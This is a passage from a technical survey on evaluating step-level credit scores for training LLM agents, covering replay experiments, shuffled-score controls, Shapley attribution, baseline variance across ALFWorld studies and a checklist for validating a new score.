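A score can still be useful for training when its rank agreement is weak. Suppose a trainer adds 0.5 to the score of whichever action the agent takes at step 4 of the cloth trajectory. Looking at the shelf now scores above washing the cloth, so the ranking is wrong. But every other action the agent could have taken at step 4 would also gain 0.5, so the expected direction of training doesn't change. Training requires a score to compare actions at the same point correctly, and finding the decisive step also requires it to compare actions at different points.

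### Choosing where to retry

A score that identifies bad steps should help rescue failed attempts. Haiyue Zhang tested this on 30 failures. For each, Zhang took the lowest-scoring of four steps and used one set of replays to find which of four alternatives at that step succeeded most often. A second set measured how often that alternative led to success, because an alternative chosen for its good results would look too good if it were judged by those same results.

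With the hindsight score, 10.2% of continuations succeeded, compared with 1.7% for rerunning the original action at the same steps. The gain was 8.54 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 20.6 after adjustment for multiple comparisons. The policy's own confidence gave the same gain, but this adds little independent evidence because it picked the same step as the hindsight score in 23 of the 30 failures.

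The gain shows that the whole procedure works, but it doesn't show that the score chose good steps. When Haiyue Zhang picked a step at random and used the same rule to choose the alternative, 6.9% of continuations succeeded. The hindsight score's lead over this random choice was 3.33 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3), and the judge's was 3.54 points (interval 0 to 9.0).

A further calculation divides the gain of 8.54 points into three parts by comparing the chosen step with the average of the four steps in each attempt:

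| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| The selected alternative does better at the chosen step than at an average step | 2.34 |
| At an average step, the selected alternative does better than the original action | 3.75 |
| The original action does worse at the chosen step than at an average step | 2.45 |

Only the 2.34 points measure how much choosing the step improved the final success rate, and their interval also includes zero. The 3.75 points come from trying several alternatives and keeping a good one, which doesn't require a score.

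The test was too small to settle the question. Haiyue Zhang estimates that if the hindsight score really beat a random step by 5 points, a test on 30 failures would detect this only about 45% of the time. About 80 failures would probably be enough.

Including the outcome in the hindsight prompt didn't clearly help either. Removing it left the success rate unchanged at 10.2%. A new set of replays used the score to choose from nearly every step of the same 30 attempts. The success rate was 6.5% with the outcome in the prompt and 7.3% without it, a difference well within the noise.

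### Controls that a convincing test needs

Shuffled scores are just as useful in training as in a ranking check. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, trained a 14-billion-parameter agent on simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop. They distributed the same advantage over the steps of each attempt in different ways, then measured performance after a single update from the same recorded attempts:

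| How the advantage was distributed | Average score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Equally over all steps | 0.563 |
| Only on steps that brought the database closer to the goal | 0.510 |
| On random steps, with the same concentration | 0.513 |

Crediting random steps (last row) did about as well as the method, so the harm seems to come from concentrating the credit rather than from crediting the wrong steps. In 98% of attempts, all the measured progress came from one step, the final change to the database. Success required five to eight calls, including looking up the customer, the order and the product, but these lookups got no credit. However, the random version had only four training runs, and the comparison doesn't show what would happen over a long training run.

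*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the balance between whole-attempt and step credit from one decision to the next. Its method reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, about four points more than when the same balances were assigned at random to decisions, so their placement did matter there.

Repeating a run with the same setup shows how much results can differ by chance. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) compares a simulated fire with and without one agent's actions. The agent's credit was never negative when both versions used the same random draws, but it was negative 46.9% of the time when the draws were independent. A single pair of independent runs can therefore make a harmless action look damaging.

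Sharing random draws between two language model runs is difficult because their text soon diverges. Zhang's survey therefore recommends that researchers run nominally identical branches several times, report how much the branches differ, and state exactly what they restored.

A fair training comparison also needs equal amounts of training and computation, including any replays and judge calls. In one experiment, Haiyue Zhang trained seven versions of an agent with different rules for assigning credit, including shuffled and inverted scores. Rules that gave credit to fewer steps kept fewer training examples, and the number of updates differed by about a factor of ten. In the August abstract, Zhang attributed the differences between the trained models to the number of updates. In the October version, Zhang says the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of training from the effect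 of the scores' content. The experiment also couldn't have detected small gains, since the smallest detectable effects ranged from 7.8 to 36.4 points.

Training two agents for the same amount of time doesn't make their comparison useful if the scores rarely affect the training. A later experiment gave one agent hindsight scores and another agent scores produced the same way but without knowledge of the outcome. Both agents began with 77 successes on 128 tasks. After six updates, the agent with hindsight scores had 70 and the other had 72. Only 7 of the 96 groups in the hindsight agent's training contained attempts with different rewards, so the scores had little chance to affect what it learned.

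### Testing on tasks with known answers

None of these controls shows a step's true contribution, which can be known only in a task built so that the designer decides which steps matter. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses small artificial processes built this way. The tool restores a failed run to a chosen step, draws a new action from the same policy, lets the policy continue, and repeats this many times. The step's effect is the resulting drop in the failure rate.

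Even a correct replay can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose a process has three steps, only step 2 matters, and it goes wrong half the time. The recorded run failed because step 2 went wrong. Redrawing step 2 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 50%. Redrawing step 1 has the same effect, because the later steps, including step 2, run again. Redrawing step 3 changes nothing. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. In a three-step process with a planted decisive step, this rule identified that step.

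That rule identifies only one step, so it can't divide responsibility between steps. In Shah's other test, a process fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, which lowers the failure rate from 100% to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Redrawing only the later step lowers it to 30%. The two effects, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to 1.61, which is more than the total effect of 0.91.

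The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, avoids this double counting. It averages a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be fixed as recorded. Fixing either step first raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, an effect of 0.21. Fixing it second raises the rate from 30% to 100%, an effect of 0.70. Each step's Shapley value is therefore (0.21 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third.

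Passing such a test shows that a method can find the answer in a small process with plenty of repetitions, but not how many repetitions a real agent needs. Haiyue Zhang's two sets measure that number. A planted test for judges can be as simple as adding a useless step to a successful attempt, as Hu and colleagues did for RedundancyBench.

### Why training gains don't compare across papers

The usual evidence for a step score is its lead over GRPO, but GRPO's own result varies a great deal. The table shows three studies that trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld:

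| Study | GRPO | GiGPO | GiGPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 72.8% | 86.7% | 13.9 points |
| Wen and colleagues | 78.1% | 86.7% | 8.6 points |
| Fan and colleagues | 66.3% | 86.3% | 20.0 points |

GiGPO performed almost identically in all three, but its largest lead is more than double its smallest. On tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, GRPO's success rates were 53.7%, 81.8% and 38.2%, respectively. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* reports an even higher overall result, 85.9%, for a version of its method that uses only whole-attempt credit.

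Chance explains some of this. The standard deviation between runs for GRPO was 3.6 points in Feng and colleagues' study and 2.3 points in the study by Wen and colleagues. Studies also differ in their test tasks, step limits and other settings.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Liu and colleagues' best judge-trained policy reaches 82.9%, which is 10.1 points above the GRPO result they copied from Feng and colleagues. It would be 4.8 points above Wen and colleagues' GRPO result and 3 points below the whole-attempt result of 85.9%. None of these comparisons is sound, because isolating the effect of the scores requires a baseline trained in the same set-up.

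Gains may not carry over to other tasks either. *SeekJudge* (2026) added a judge's score for each step to the training of agents that operate computers. Compared with training on one reward for the whole attempt, one model's test success fell by 1.7 points in a web browser, rose by 1.5 in a presentation program and fell by 10.0 on operating-system tasks.

### A procedure for checking a new score

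The cheap checks can rule out a bad score within hours, so it makes sense to do them first:

1. Write down what the score is supposed to measure. Zhang's survey proposes a standard form for this, the CA-ID Card. It records the unit that gets credit, the action it is compared with, what the test restores, who finishes the task, how many repetitions there are, and how the score enters training.
2. Score a few hundred attempts by the current policy, both successes and failures. Subtract each attempt's average, then check whether useful steps score above useless ones. Compare the result with shuffled scores, with scores that simply rise toward the end, and with the policy's own confidence. Stop here if the new score doesn't beat them.
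3. Plant some known cases. Add a useless look, repeat a finished step, or undo a step and do it again. Give a judge the same search with a successful and an unsuccessful ending, and see whether its score for the search changes.
4. Average the scores for each kind of action. If a kind of action that the task requires scores below the overall average, as buying did on WebShop, compare such actions only with others of the same kind.
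5. Replay a sample of steps twice with different random seeds. Report how well the two sets agree on both size and order, and how many steps tie. Only then compare the score with replay, and judge it over the whole sample, because results for single steps are rarely reliable.
6. If the score will choose where to restart failed attempts, compare its choices with random steps. Use the same rule for choosing the new action in both cases, and measure success on replays that played no part in the choice.
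7. Train small agents with the outcome reward alone, with the new scores, and with the same scores shuffled within each attempt. Give all three the same starting model, tasks, number of updates and total computation, and repeat each run with several seeds. Record how often the scores actually changed an advantage.
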